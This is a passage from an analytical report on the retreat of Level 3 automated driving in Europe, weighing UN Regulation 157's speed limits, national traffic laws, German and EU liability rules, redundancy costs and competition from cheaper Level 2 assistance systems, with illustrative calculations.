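A more persuasive version of the claim is about timing. Carmakers choose a car's sensors and computers years before launch, and those planning new models in 2020 had only a 60 km/h rule to design for. Germany's proposal for 130 km/h took 28 months to come into force, a delay long enough that a carmaker can miss a whole model generation. Audi's development chief, Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, gave a similar reason for abandoning Traffic Jam Pilot in the A8. He said the car had already gone through a substantial part of its life cycle, according to J.D. Power's *Audi Traffic Jam Pilot Level 3 Driving Assistance Tech Delayed*. Audi had been waiting for any rule at all, but a carmaker waiting for a less restrictive rule faces the same problem.

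Carmakers could, however, seek approval outside Regulation 157. EU law allowed a member state to support an individual application for new technology, and according to the Bundesregierung's report, authorities could have approved automated driving in this way at any time. As of April 2021, no carmaker had tried this in Germany. The route had drawbacks: the member state had to defend the application before an EU committee, and the approval could be limited in time or number. Still, a company with a working 130 km/h system and confidence in its market could have applied. The government suggested that none had because carmakers needed a great deal of time and effort to make the technology mature enough.

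Audi's reason for limiting the A8's system to 60 km/h in 2017 fits that explanation. A spokesperson told Driverless that a faster system with 99.9% accuracy was not viable because the company wanted 99.9999%, or one error in a million rather than one in a thousand. If other carmakers were in a similar position in 2020, the speed limit prohibited something they could not yet build.

### National traffic laws

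Type approval applies to the car, and national law governs what the driver may do in it. UNECE, the UN commission under which governments negotiate vehicle regulations, notes in the introduction to Regulation 157 that the regulation's requirements do not affect national rules on driver behaviour. A separate UN forum on road safety was still discussing those rules when the drafters wrote the text. A country that recognises a German approval may therefore still penalise the car's driver for reading a newspaper.

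Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn away from the traffic and the controls, provided they stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system asks or when the need is obvious. Few other countries followed quickly, and S&P Global names only Croatia and the Czech Republic. When BMW launched Personal Pilot, CAR magazine tested it in the Czech Republic. Its article *We try Personal Pilot* (2024) reported that the system was not yet approved for use in the UK, although the UK applies Regulation 157.

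Carmakers complain far more openly about rules that differ between countries than about speed. Massing told James that it was hard to explain these differences to drivers. In Audi's *Sleeping while Driving into the Weekend?*, the company's general counsel, Uta Klawitter, warned that without harmonised rules drivers could use their cars only in a limited area and the technical differences between countries would become extremely complex. But she ranked this third among the obstacles, behind the technology and public trust.

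The industry's associations agree. Germany's VDA complained that a self-driving car would practically need reprogramming at every European border, according to Table.Media's *VDA calls for uniform data and digital policy*. The VDA's position paper (2024) calls for a harmonised approval process and quick changes to national traffic law. ACEA's *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2024) asks the EU to update and harmonise traffic rules so that progress is not confined to a few member states. The Bundestag's research service noted in 2026 that even in Germany, according to studies and industry statements, the law is slowing the market for Level 3 and Level 4.

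Some of these demands have little to do with Regulation 157, which does not limit how many vehicles can be produced or registered. The VDA wants the EU to extend its framework for small production runs to mass production, and ACEA wants the EU to lift restrictions on the number of automated vehicles that owners can register. Both demands concern EU rules for fully automated vehicles.

The patchwork hurts Level 3 mainly by leaving a carmaker fewer buyers over whom to spread its fixed costs. Suppose, again for illustration, that each sale leaves €2,000 after the cost of equipment and support. The carmaker then needs 50,000 buyers to recover every €100 million it spends on development and validation, which is a lot to find in one country among people who can afford a 7 Series or an S-Class. New traffic laws would not have opened the other markets immediately, because Drive Pilot also needs a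 detailed map of each country's roads, as Massing acknowledged.

Approvals have not carried over from one country to another as smoothly as the treaty suggests, either. A 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require a manufacturer to summarise its testing and its assessment of traffic rules for every territory where the system can be active. The authorities in those territories would get at least 30 days' notice before approval. OICA and CLEPA oppose mandatory advance notice.

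The complaint that too few countries acted on Regulation 157 in their national laws is well founded, but a looser speed limit would not have fixed that. Having only one European country to sell in made it harder to recover the development costs, but it does not explain why German buyers showed so little interest. Drivers in Germany had been allowed to look away since 2017, and Drive Pilot covered the whole autobahn network, yet both companies reported too little demand.

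## The case that liability deterred carmakers

Carmakers may also have retreated from Level 3 because they did not want to pay for crashes. S&P Global's analysts treat the manufacturer as liable at Level 3 and blame that liability for the narrow operating domains. If they are right, the regulation's 60 km/h limit mattered less than it seems, because liability would have led carmakers to keep their systems slow anyway.

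German law governed most of the Level 3 driving that Regulation 157 made possible, and it does not make the manufacturer automatically liable because a Level 3 system was on. At both Level 2 and Level 3, the owner's insurer pays first, and the manufacturer can be liable if its product was defective. Level 3 mainly changes the driver's position. A Level 2 driver who reads a phone and hits the car in front is at fault, and that usually settles who is to blame. A Level 3 driver is allowed to read the phone, so if the system was on and had not issued a takeover request, the most likely remaining explanation for the crash is that the system failed.

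We therefore need to test whether Level 3 increases the manufacturer's share of crash costs, and whether carmakers considered the increase too expensive or too uncertain.

### Driver, keeper and manufacturer in German law

Germany added automated driving to its Road Traffic Act in 2017. The Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1909, as amended to May 2026), permits automated driving only when the driver uses the function as intended. Under section 1a(4), whoever activates the function is still the driver, even while the car steers itself. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets the Act's technical conditions, such as being able to obey traffic law and recognise when the driver needs to take over.

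The 2017 reform did not create a new liability regime for these cars, as the law firm Ashurst points out. The general rules apply, as set out in the official English translation, Flügel's *Road Traffic Act* (2021). Under section 7, the keeper, normally the owner, must compensate anyone injured by the car's operation, even if nobody was at fault. The only general exception is force majeure. Drivers are also liable under section 18, unless they can show that they were not at fault.

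The reform raised the limits on strict liability. Section 12 sets them at €5 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property damage, but doubles them to €10 million and €2 million if an automated driving function caused the damage. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, by the law firm CMS, dates the doubling for personal injury to 2017. Parliament therefore made the keeper's side liable for more when an automated system causes the damage, but left the manufacturer under ordinary product liability law.

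German critics at the time worried more about drivers and owners than about carmakers. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, objected that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver, according to a 2017 Bundestag document. The reinsurer Gen Re also read the law as holding the driver responsible, because the person who switches the system on remains the driver.

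### Who pays after a crash

Suppose an S-Class built in 2024 is travelling at 50 km/h on the autobahn with Drive Pilot on. Its owner is at the wheel, answering emails. The traffic ahead stops. The system issues no transition demand and brakes too late, and the car hits a stationary Golf. The Golf's driver hurts her neck, and her losses come to €50,000.

She claims against the keeper of the S-Class, whose compulsory motor insurance pays. She does not have to show that anyone made a mistake or that the software was faulty. The insurer cannot defend the claim by calling the crash an unavoidable event, because section 17(3) of the *Road Traffic Act* rules out that defence when a defect in the vehicle or a malfunction of its equipment caused the crash. The insurer could argue that the Golf contributed to the accident, but that argument would probably fail because the Golf was standing still in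 a queue.

The owner, as driver, has a good defence to a claim based on fault. The law allowed him to look away, and he received no request to take over and had no obvious reason to do so. The injured woman is still compensated, because the insurer must cover the keeper's liability.

Once the insurer has paid, it takes over her claim against anyone else liable for the same damage, which may include Mercedes. To recover the €50,000 under product liability law, it has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Expert analysis of an automated driving system could easily cost much of that sum, so an insurer may not pursue smaller claims. If Mercedes pays, it may try to recover the money from a supplier whose sensor or software caused the failure.

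In *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, Pütz, Murphy and colleagues examined the German framework after the 2017 reform and found that several barriers hinder the shift of liability costs away from the owner. They regard this as a defect in the law, but it subsidizes carmakers, because motor insurers and the people who pay their premiums bear part of the cost of the systems' errors.

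The result changes with the level of automation and with what the driver did:

| What happened before the car hit the queue | Keeper's insurer | Driver | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 system on, driver reading | Pays first | At fault | Liable if a defect contributed, but can seek a share from the driver |
| Level 3 system on, no transition demand | Pays first | Probably not at fault | The obvious target for recovery |
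| Level 3 system on, driver ignored a demand | Pays first | Probably at fault | Liable if a defect contributed, but can seek a share from the driver |

The last row includes a difficult case. If the crash came six seconds after a transition demand, the system still had to keep driving and should have avoided the Golf. But the Road Traffic Act also requires the driver to take over "without delay", which a Bundestag paper interprets as without culpable hesitation, judged case by case. A court could find both the driver and the product at fault.

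An injured Level 3 driver is in a worse position than the woman in the Golf. Under section 8, the keeper is not strictly liable to anyone who was "active in the operation of the motor vehicle", and that probably includes a person whom section 1a(4) defines as the driver. A driver hurt while reading emails would then have to rely on private accident insurance or claim against another road user or the manufacturer, so Mercedes could face claims from its own customers.

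### What the recorded data prove

The Road Traffic Act also requires these cars to store their position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault, according to *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen*, a position paper from ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club.

In the example, the record would show that Drive Pilot was on and had made no demand. That is strong evidence for the driver, who would otherwise struggle to show he was not at fault. If a demand had gone unanswered, the same record would help Mercedes.

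These entries establish who was driving, but not whether the car drove badly. They do not show what the sensors detected, why the car braked late, or whether the driver should have noticed an obvious problem, which is the other situation in which the law requires him to take over. An insurer needs engineering data to prove a defect, and the manufacturer holds those data.

Even access to the basic record was uncertain. ADAC complained that the law had not settled where the data would be stored or how people entitled to the data would get them. According to Ashurst, the manufacturer collects the black box data and passes them to the authorities on request, but third parties may receive them only in depersonalised form.

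### Promises to accept responsibility

Reports about Level 3 often mention that Mercedes accepts responsibility while its system is driving. Philipp Skogstad, who ran the company's North American research and development, said in an interview for *Mercedes Is A Leader In Autonomy. You Just Haven't Seen It Yet* (George, 2024) that the manufacturer is responsible at Level 3, whereas a human driver has to supervise a Level 2 system.

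Such a remark does not commit Mercedes to pay anyone. It leaves open whether Mercedes would reimburse the owner's insurer without proof of a defect, and whether it would do so if the driver reacted slowly to a demand to take over. Skogstad was also talking about the United States, where different rules apply. In Germany, the keeper's insurer would compensate the injured woman in the Golf regardless of what Mercedes had told a journalist.

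A general promise to answer for the system's errors adds little to a carmaker's liability, because product liability law already makes it answer for defects. Giving up the right to demand proof would add much more. Public statements can still matter in court, since judges consider how a product is presented when they decide how much safety people may expect of it. Skogstad told George that human drivers can make mistakes but that "Mercedes software cannot make a mistake". He meant it as a standard for his engineers, but a claimant's lawyer could use it effectively against Mercedes.

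### The new product liability directive

The EU's law on defective products dates from 1985. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies from 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product, whether or not it is built into a car. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways relevant to a case like the Golf's.

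Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that one is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. An insurer that has taken over the victim's rights can also bring the claim.

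Another presumption makes Regulation 157 relevant to who pays. It applies when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. The regulation's rules on avoiding collisions are such requirements, so an insurer that could reconstruct the distances might argue that the collision itself shows a breach. This argument is easier to make when the regulation is more exact, but courts would still have to decide whether one failure on the road is enough to show that the product does not comply.

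Type approval gives the manufacturer no such advantage in return. Compliance with the law is a defence only if complying caused the defect. A carmaker might use this defence if a car stopped in a live lane because the original regulation required it to stay there, but could not use it if the car braked too late.

The directive also makes the manufacturer liable after the sale for faulty updates, and for failing to supply updates that the car needs to stay safe, as long as it controls the software. Victims generally have ten years from when the product came onto the market to bring a claim, and a substantial modification starts a new period. An update that raised a system's top speed, as Mercedes's did in 2024, could count as such a modification if it increased the risk and the original risk assessment had not foreseen the change. Ten years of software maintenance is a serious commitment for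 a feature that only a few thousand people bought.

As first published, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive covered those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), issued in May, corrected this to "after 8 December".

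Member states have to put the directive into national law by the same date. Germany's justice ministry presented a draft in September 2025, and the German chambers of commerce expected more litigation and noted that the new law would not cap liability (DIHK, *Product liability extended*). The Bundestag scheduled its final vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria was slower, and by 4 December its government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

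The new rules don't apply to cars already on the market. The S-Class in the example stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030, as do the other Level 3 cars Mercedes and BMW had already sold. The new rules would have applied to their successors. In early 2026, Mercedes and BMW decided what to put into cars they would sell for years after December, and dropping Level 3 meant those cars would avoid the harsher rules for eyes-off driving. The timing fits the liability explanation, but neither company has drawn the connection, and mid-life updates were due in 2026 anyway.

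### How liability shrinks the operating domain

A manufacturer's expected liability for one car is roughly

expected cost = distance driven × crashes per kilometre × cost per crash × manufacturer's share

Only the distance driven with the system on counts, and only the crashes for which the car is to blame. A larger operating domain increases that distance. A domain that includes higher speeds also makes each crash more expensive, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of speed. A car has 4.7 times as much energy at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h.

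In the earlier example of a driver with 150 motorway hours a year, a jam system was usable for 12 hours, or 480 km at an average of 40 km/h. A full-speed system was usable for 120 hours, or 12,000 km at 100 km/h. The remaining figures in this table are illustrative and assume that jams produce more crashes per kilometre but that each crash costs less.

| System | Distance a year | Crashes per million km | Cost per crash | Manufacturer's share | Expected cost a year |
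|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, jams only | 480 km | 4 | €5,000 | 50% | €4.80 |
| Level 3, all motorway speeds | 12,000 km | 1 | €30,000 | 50% | €180 |
| Level 2+, all motorway speeds | 12,000 km | 1 | €30,000 | 5% | €18 |

Widening the domain multiplies the liability by almost 40. A carmaker can therefore reduce its exposure by excluding rain, darkness or high speed, and would have reason to do so even if the regulation had no limits of its own. Carmakers may have declared some of the limits that made Level 3 unattractive to buyers in order to manage their liability, so liability and a small domain are not separate explanations. The regulation's cap also meant that carmakers did not have to choose whether to accept the liability of a wider domain, a choice they might have found uncomfortable.

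Liability also depends on how good the technology is. If engineers could show that a full-speed system would cause one crash in 100 million kilometres, the €180 would fall to €1.80 and liability would be a minor concern. A company that fears liability at 130 km/h may doubt that its system is ready for that speed, and the approval authority would ask for proof that it is.

Judging by the table, average compensation also seems too small to have deterred anyone from selling a jam system. Expected compensation is about €19 over four years, for an option that sold for around €6,000. Even at full speed, it is only €1.50 per hour of use. If the driver values a free hour at €20, the system would have to crash about 13 times as often before compensation cancelled out the benefit.

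A carmaker's board probably worries most about rare disasters, which average costs don't capture. The same software error can be present in every car of a model, so a single crash may lead to a recall, and a fatal one can damage a brand that sells hundreds of thousands of other cars. A small fleet also leaves the company few cars over which to spread the cost of a bad year. If 5,000 cars had the jam system, their combined expected cost would be €24,000 a year, and one €5 million claim would equal more than 200 years of that cost. This fear is rational but hard to measure, and it would be strongest before a company has much experience on the road.

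### How much liability explains

The liability theory does not easily explain the timing of the withdrawals. The German rules on drivers and keepers had been in place since 2017, and Mercedes and BMW accepted that burden when they launched Drive Pilot in 2022 and Personal Pilot in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain why they withdrew the systems in 2026. The only change in liability law was the new directive, which worsened the manufacturer's position but did not alter who pays first. The reasons the companies gave, limited benefit and weak demand, explain the timing better, because by 2026 they had sales results that they had lacked at launch.

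Liability may explain more about the carmakers that never applied for approval. They could see little benefit and a new legal risk, and they had little to lose by not applying. S&P Global still expects heavier legal exposure to slow Level 3 through 2030. Its view of the industry is informed, but its article includes no loss figures or internal documents to support this expectation. S&P Global also states that manufacturers are liable without mentioning the keeper's insurer.

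BMW's hands-off assistant works at up to 130 km/h and the driver remains fully responsible, as heise reported, whereas its eyes-off system stopped at 60 km/h. A company afraid of liability would choose this combination, but so would a company whose software still needed a human to catch its errors.

Court judgments can hardly settle the question yet. Under the assumptions in the table, 5,000 cars with a jam system would cover 2.4 million kilometres a year and cause about ten crashes, most of them minor. Insurers tend to settle such cases among themselves, and the sums would seldom justify a dispute over software. Nicolas expects the courts will also have to decide when a software error gives rise to a claim under the new law. Carmakers deciding in 2026 whether to build a faster Level 3 system therefore had to estimate their liability with very few past claims to go on, under rules that no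 court had yet applied.

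## The case that cost and cheaper assistance systems deterred carmakers

On this view, Level 3 lost out to advanced Level 2 systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel at normal motorway speeds and cost buyers far less. Level 2 systems also leave the driver responsible, which made them a simpler product to sell for carmakers that found their liability at Level 3 hard to estimate.

### What the car must do when something breaks

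Much of the extra hardware in a Level 3 car is there to handle the seconds after a failure. If the power steering fails at 60 km/h in a Level 2 car, the driver is already watching the road and can grip the wheel. Regulation 171, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, therefore lets the system withdraw its assistance after a fault, as long as it does so safely and the driver can cope.

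A driver using a Level 3 system may be reading when something fails, and Regulation 157 requires the active system to "manage all situations including failures". Even an automatic stop needs working brakes and steering, so the car needs a fail-operational design, meaning one that keeps working after a fault. This requires a second way to steer and brake, and a second power supply.

In theory, a backup makes a dangerous failure far rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that a steering unit fails once in 100,000 hours. If the car has two independent units, the danger is that the second fails in the 10 seconds or so before the driver takes over. That would happen about once in 1.8 trillion hours. Real systems are much less reliable than this because a single cause, such as a flat battery or a software error, can disable both units. The backup therefore needs its own power supply and often its own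 design, which account for much of the expense.

The car also needs backup sensors, because Regulation 157 does not normally count losing a single sensor as a severe failure. The car therefore usually has to keep driving on the remaining sensors while it waits for the driver to take over.

Above 60 km/h, the 2022 amendment adds another demand. The car must be able to change lanes during its automatic stop, which requires sensors to the side and rear. If the system sees nobody in the next lane, it must allow for a vehicle just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 km/h over the limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. For an ordinary lane change at 80 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit, the closing speed is then 22.2 m/s. The other driver may have to brake at no more than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, and must stay at least one second's travel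 behind. The sensors therefore have to reach back

22.2 × 0.4 + 22.2² / (2 × 3) + 22.2 × 1.0 ≈ 113 metres

A Level 2 car that changes lanes by itself also needs sensors to the side and rear, so they distinguish Level 3 from Level 2 less clearly than duplicate brakes and steering do.

### What Mercedes would have to add

Mercedes's new Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, handles city traffic and lane changes but is not designed to keep operating after a component fails. WardsAuto reported, after conversations with the company, that turning it into a Level 3 system would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power. Mercedes could keep the sensors, including a lidar, and the central computer.

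This may understate the work. Mercedes-Benz's April fact sheet, *MB.DRIVE* (2026), lists up to 10 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. The total is up to 27 sensors, compared with more than 35 in the old Drive Pilot. Lidar may be available only on certain models or in certain markets. If most cars lack it, Mercedes would have to add it.

The list also covers only hardware. S&P Global includes extensive validation and continuous monitoring among the costs of Level 3, and both are largely fixed costs. A hypothetical €200 million development programme would cost €40,000 a car if 5,000 people bought the option and €400 a car if 500,000 did. Cheap assistance systems can reach the larger volume because carmakers fit them across their ranges.

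Carmakers would need most of the duplicate hardware even without Regulation 157, because no responsible company would let a driver read in a car that a single fault could leave without brakes. The regulation affects the cost mainly through the proof it requires and through its speed limit, which left fewer buyers to share the cost.

### What a BMW customer could buy

In early 2026, BMW's German customers could compare the two approaches directly, although in different cars.

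| | Personal Pilot L3 | Motorway and City Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 7 Series | iX3 |
| Price | About €6,000 | €1,450 |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Driver's eyes | May leave the road | Must stay on the road |
| Use in towns | No | Stops at red lights and drives off again |
| Availability | Germany | Nine countries for the motorway function |

In its announcement *Smart, safe, symbiotic*, BMW Group says the cheaper system also changes lanes once the driver confirms with a glance in the mirror, and stays on through motorway junctions to the end of the exit. When BMW dropped Level 3 from the 7 Series, electrive expected the replacement system to cost about the same in that car as in the iX3.

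For the driver described earlier, who spends 150 hours a year on motorways, a traffic-jam system cost €125 per usable hour. A Level 2 system that works at all motorway speeds in the same weather is usable for 120 hours a year instead of 12, and costs about €3 per usable hour over four years. If BMW had cut the price of Personal Pilot to €1,450, it would still have cost this driver €30 per usable hour.

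These hours are not equally valuable, since only Level 3 lets the driver do something else. Let H be the value to the driver of an hour spent looking away, and S the value of an hour with hands free but eyes on the road. Over four years, Level 3 is the better purchase if

48H − 6,000 > 480S − 1,450

If S is €5, H must exceed about €145, compared with €125 if the cheaper system didn't exist. The cheaper system therefore made Level 3 somewhat harder to justify, but Level 3 was already not worth buying for this driver because of its price and the few hours it could be used.

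Good Level 2 systems may do more to hold back the next generation of Level 3, which works at all motorway speeds, than they did to end the first. Suppose the new Level 3 system costs €12,000, and the driver values a free hour (H) at €30 and an hour of supervised assistance (S) at €10. Without a Level 2 alternative, the system is worth buying, because 480 free hours are worth €14,400, a gain of €2,400. But a Level 2 system provides €4,800 of comfort for €1,450, a gain of €3,350, so the driver chooses that instead.

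### What is known about demand

There is little evidence from customers. According to BMWBlog, Personal Pilot's price is why few 7 Series buyers chose it. Without sales figures, it is impossible to tell how many people the price put off and how many wanted a system that worked more often.

BMW says its customers have driven more than 200 million kilometres hands-free with its Level 2 Highway Assistant. The figure comes from a press release promoting the feature and covers several model ranges, including the 7 Series. It shows that people use the system, but not what they would pay for it. In the 7 Series, the Level 3 option added only the freedom to look away in slow traffic.

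S&P Global forecasts that Level 2+ will grow much faster than Level 3 from 2026 to 2030 and become the mainstream form of automation. It also expects cheaper sensors, stronger computers and better AI development tools to make later Level 3 programmes more viable than the first ones. Its published article gives no figures for the growth forecast. Its parent business sells those figures to carmakers and suppliers, which gives the firm a reason to advertise its forecasts but no obvious reason to favour one level over the other.

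### How Regulation 171 opened a second route

Carmakers had been asking for more freedom at Level 2 for years. Slides by Bocharov (2021) on the UN's vehicle rules include a list of the industry's main requests, among them hands-off systems and manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. This list may be a better guide to what carmakers wanted to sell than their near silence about Regulation 157's speed limit.

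Carmakers did not wait for the new rule. BMW launched its Highway Assistant in the 5 Series in 2023 under a limited German exemption. In March 2024, an EU committee approved hands-off systems from BMW and Ford for use across the bloc, according to *EU approves ‘hands off’ level 2 driving systems despite safety fears* (2024), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels. Ford's approval used the exemption for new technology in Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, according to RDW. No carmaker in Germany had used that exemption for Level 3 by April 2021. The companies were evidently willing to argue for an exemption when they had a product they expected to sell.

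Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 and made such exemptions unnecessary for many systems. Its first version left the paragraph on system-initiated manoeuvres blank. The first major amendment covered these manoeuvres and allowed systems to omit requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024). That amendment came into force on 26 September 2025 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2025, Spanish edition). BMW announced its approval for the iX3 about five weeks later.

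A single approval under Regulation 171 covers all of the roughly 60 participating countries, including Britain, Japan and Australia but not the United States, Canada or China, according to newmobility.news' *BMW gains international approval for its driver assistance system (DCAS)* (2025). Regulation 157 has nearly the same formal reach, with 57 parties compared with the 61 that GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) counts for Regulation 171.

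Unlike Regulation 157, Regulation 171 does not depend on new national traffic laws, because a Level 2 driver still watches the road, as the law already expects. Even so, approval did not put the system on sale in 60 countries at once. BMWBlog listed nine where the motorway function worked in early 2026: Germany, Austria, Italy, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. Together they have about three times Germany's population, a far larger market than Personal Pilot ever had.

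The dates fit this explanation better than the liability one, since news that BMW would drop Level 3 came about four months after the company announced its international Level 2 approval.

### Whether the rules favour supervised systems

Some of Level 2's advantage comes from what regulators ask of the manufacturer. The two UN texts treat the same situations differently:

| Situation | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (Level 2) |
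|---|---|---|
| A crash threatens | The system must avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable | The system must aim to avoid the collision or make it less severe |
| Traffic rules apply | The system must obey them | The driver's involvement makes up for rules the system cannot fully follow |
| The car nears the edge of its domain | The driver must not be able to switch the system on outside it | The maker may declare limits that the system cannot detect, if it can justify their safety |

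A company whose software made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 km could not sell it as Level 3, even for traffic jams, but might be able to sell it as Level 2 for motorways and cities. The company would then have good reason to choose Level 2, which depends on human attention. If people supervise badly, strict rules for Level 3 could make the roads less safe by pushing carmakers towards a riskier product.

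The introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges part of this. It says that the better a system is, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it. It also says that monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but cannot directly detect whether a driver is mentally engaged in driving.

ETSC has made the same point about later amendments. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles backed a version of Regulation 171 that would let cars on motorways start manoeuvres while the driver's hands are off the wheel. On other roads, the driver would have to hold it. ETSC's *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe* (2026) calls this a grey zone, because the car seems to drive itself while the person remains legally responsible. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), Frank Mütze, the group's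 automation specialist, called asking people to monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second "a recipe for disaster".

Some governments had doubts too. Norway's representative said the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, and China's asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The chair of the drafting group replied, without providing that evidence, that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one.

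These critics do not want easier rules for Level 3. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Mütze argued that regulators should prohibit both functions at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. Regulators could remove the imbalance either by tightening Regulation 171 or by relaxing Regulation 157, and the argument that it steers drivers to a riskier product is not by itself a reason to prefer one over the other.

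### Supervision as a safeguard

Defenders of stricter requirements for Level 3 can reply that a driver who watches the road is a second safety system. If the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them, such errors cause a crash once every 10 million km. A Level 3 system would have to achieve that rate without a driver watching the road, so it is reasonable to demand more of its maker.

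The weakness of this reply is that the driver's vigilance depends on how reliable the software is. If the software becomes ten times better, it errs every 100,000 km. But if the driver then pays less attention and misses one error in 50, a crash occurs every 5 million km, twice as often as before. How far attention falls has to be measured, and it probably varies with how well the car monitors the driver.

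The Dutch authority RDW defends its approval of a supervised system with test results. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says it compared European data from recent Teslas that lacked the system to data from test vehicles that had it, and conducted more than 1,000 test runs. RDW did more than review documents, but test drivers may well be more alert than owners who have used the system every day for a year.

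Outsiders cannot easily check what happens with those owners. Avenoso (2026) notes in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that European manufacturers' reports go to approval authorities and are not available to researchers or the public. In the United States, manufacturers must report crashes involving these systems to a central agency. Avenoso directs ETSC, which wants the EU to create a road safety agency to do this work. ETSC also says that American research and investigations have found no clear evidence that Level 2 systems improve safety.

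### The EU vote on Tesla's system

RDW provisionally approved Tesla's supervised system on 10 April 2026 under Article 39, the same exemption that Ford had used. The system needed the exemption because it does not fully comply with Regulation 171. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objected that a committee that meets in private could allow hands-off driving in Europe's cities and on its rural roads based on one national approval.

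The committee is due to vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, which had been among the most vocal doubters, said on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). French support matters a great deal because most of the countries that had already accepted the system are small.

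Regulators have won concessions from Tesla. It renamed the system from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving, tightened its monitoring of drivers, and cut how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that in early December the European Commission still wanted further technical changes and Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

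## The case that the narrow limits were justified

Defenders of Regulation 157 argue that governments with no experience of approving self-driving cars should first allow them only in the easiest conditions, at low speeds on divided motorways, and widen the limits later. They do not count poor sales against the regulation, because its purpose is to keep dangerous cars off the road.

### The regulators' reasoning

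The drafters presented the limits as temporary, writing in the introduction to the United Nations text that the restriction to 60 km/h and to passenger cars applied "in a first step". Of the 43 parties present for the vote, 42 voted in favour and one abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Germany, one of the lead drafters, proposed 130 km/h three months later, before the regulation was in force, which suggests that it did not consider 60 km/h the right long-term limit.

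Dmitry Mariyasin, UNECE's deputy executive secretary, said at a press conference in June 2024 that safety came first and that all the rules had to be in place before autonomous vehicles could be on the streets (UNECE, *Regulating autonomous vehicles*, 2024). He added that nobody yet knew whether such vehicles would be "more of a problem or more of a solution". That uncertainty is a good reason to start with a small operating domain, where a mistake harms fewer people before someone corrects it.

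François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, called regulations an enabler and gave hydrogen cars as an example. The rules for them are ready and manufacturers could sell them in large numbers if they wanted to, but few people drive them. By that standard, Regulation 157 succeeded once a carmaker could apply for approval. The comparison makes the regulation look less restrictive than it was, though, because the hydrogen rules do not confine a car to traffic jams.

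Richard Damm, who chaired the working party, described a stepwise approach and acknowledged that there were only a few Level 3 approvals. He blamed cost, which kept the systems in luxury cars. He did not mention the speed limit, and had little reason to, since the working party had drafted it.

The UN's newer rules for fully automated driving have had a similar reception. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

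### What changes between 60 and 130 km/h

The table compares the kinetic energy (½mv²) of a two-tonne car at the original limit, at the later limit of 130 km/h, and at 80 km/h.

| | 60 km/h | 80 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 278 kJ | 494 kJ | 1,304 kJ |
| Distance covered in the 10 seconds after a transition demand | 167 m | 222 m | 361 m |
| Stopping distance at 5 m/s² | 28 m | 49 m | 130 m |
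| Impact speed if the car brakes half a second late | 33 km/h | 38 km/h | 48 km/h |

The 4.7-fold difference in energy between 60 and 130 km/h describes the worst case, in which the system misses an obstacle and never brakes. The last row shows the effect of braking late. If a car travelling at speed v has exactly enough room to stop at a deceleration of a, but starts braking t seconds late, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2avt). The impact energy is then proportional to v rather than v², so it is about 2.2 times as high from 130 km/h as from 60.

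After a transition demand at 130 km/h, the system must handle whatever happens over the next 361 metres while the driver puts down a phone and works out what is going on.

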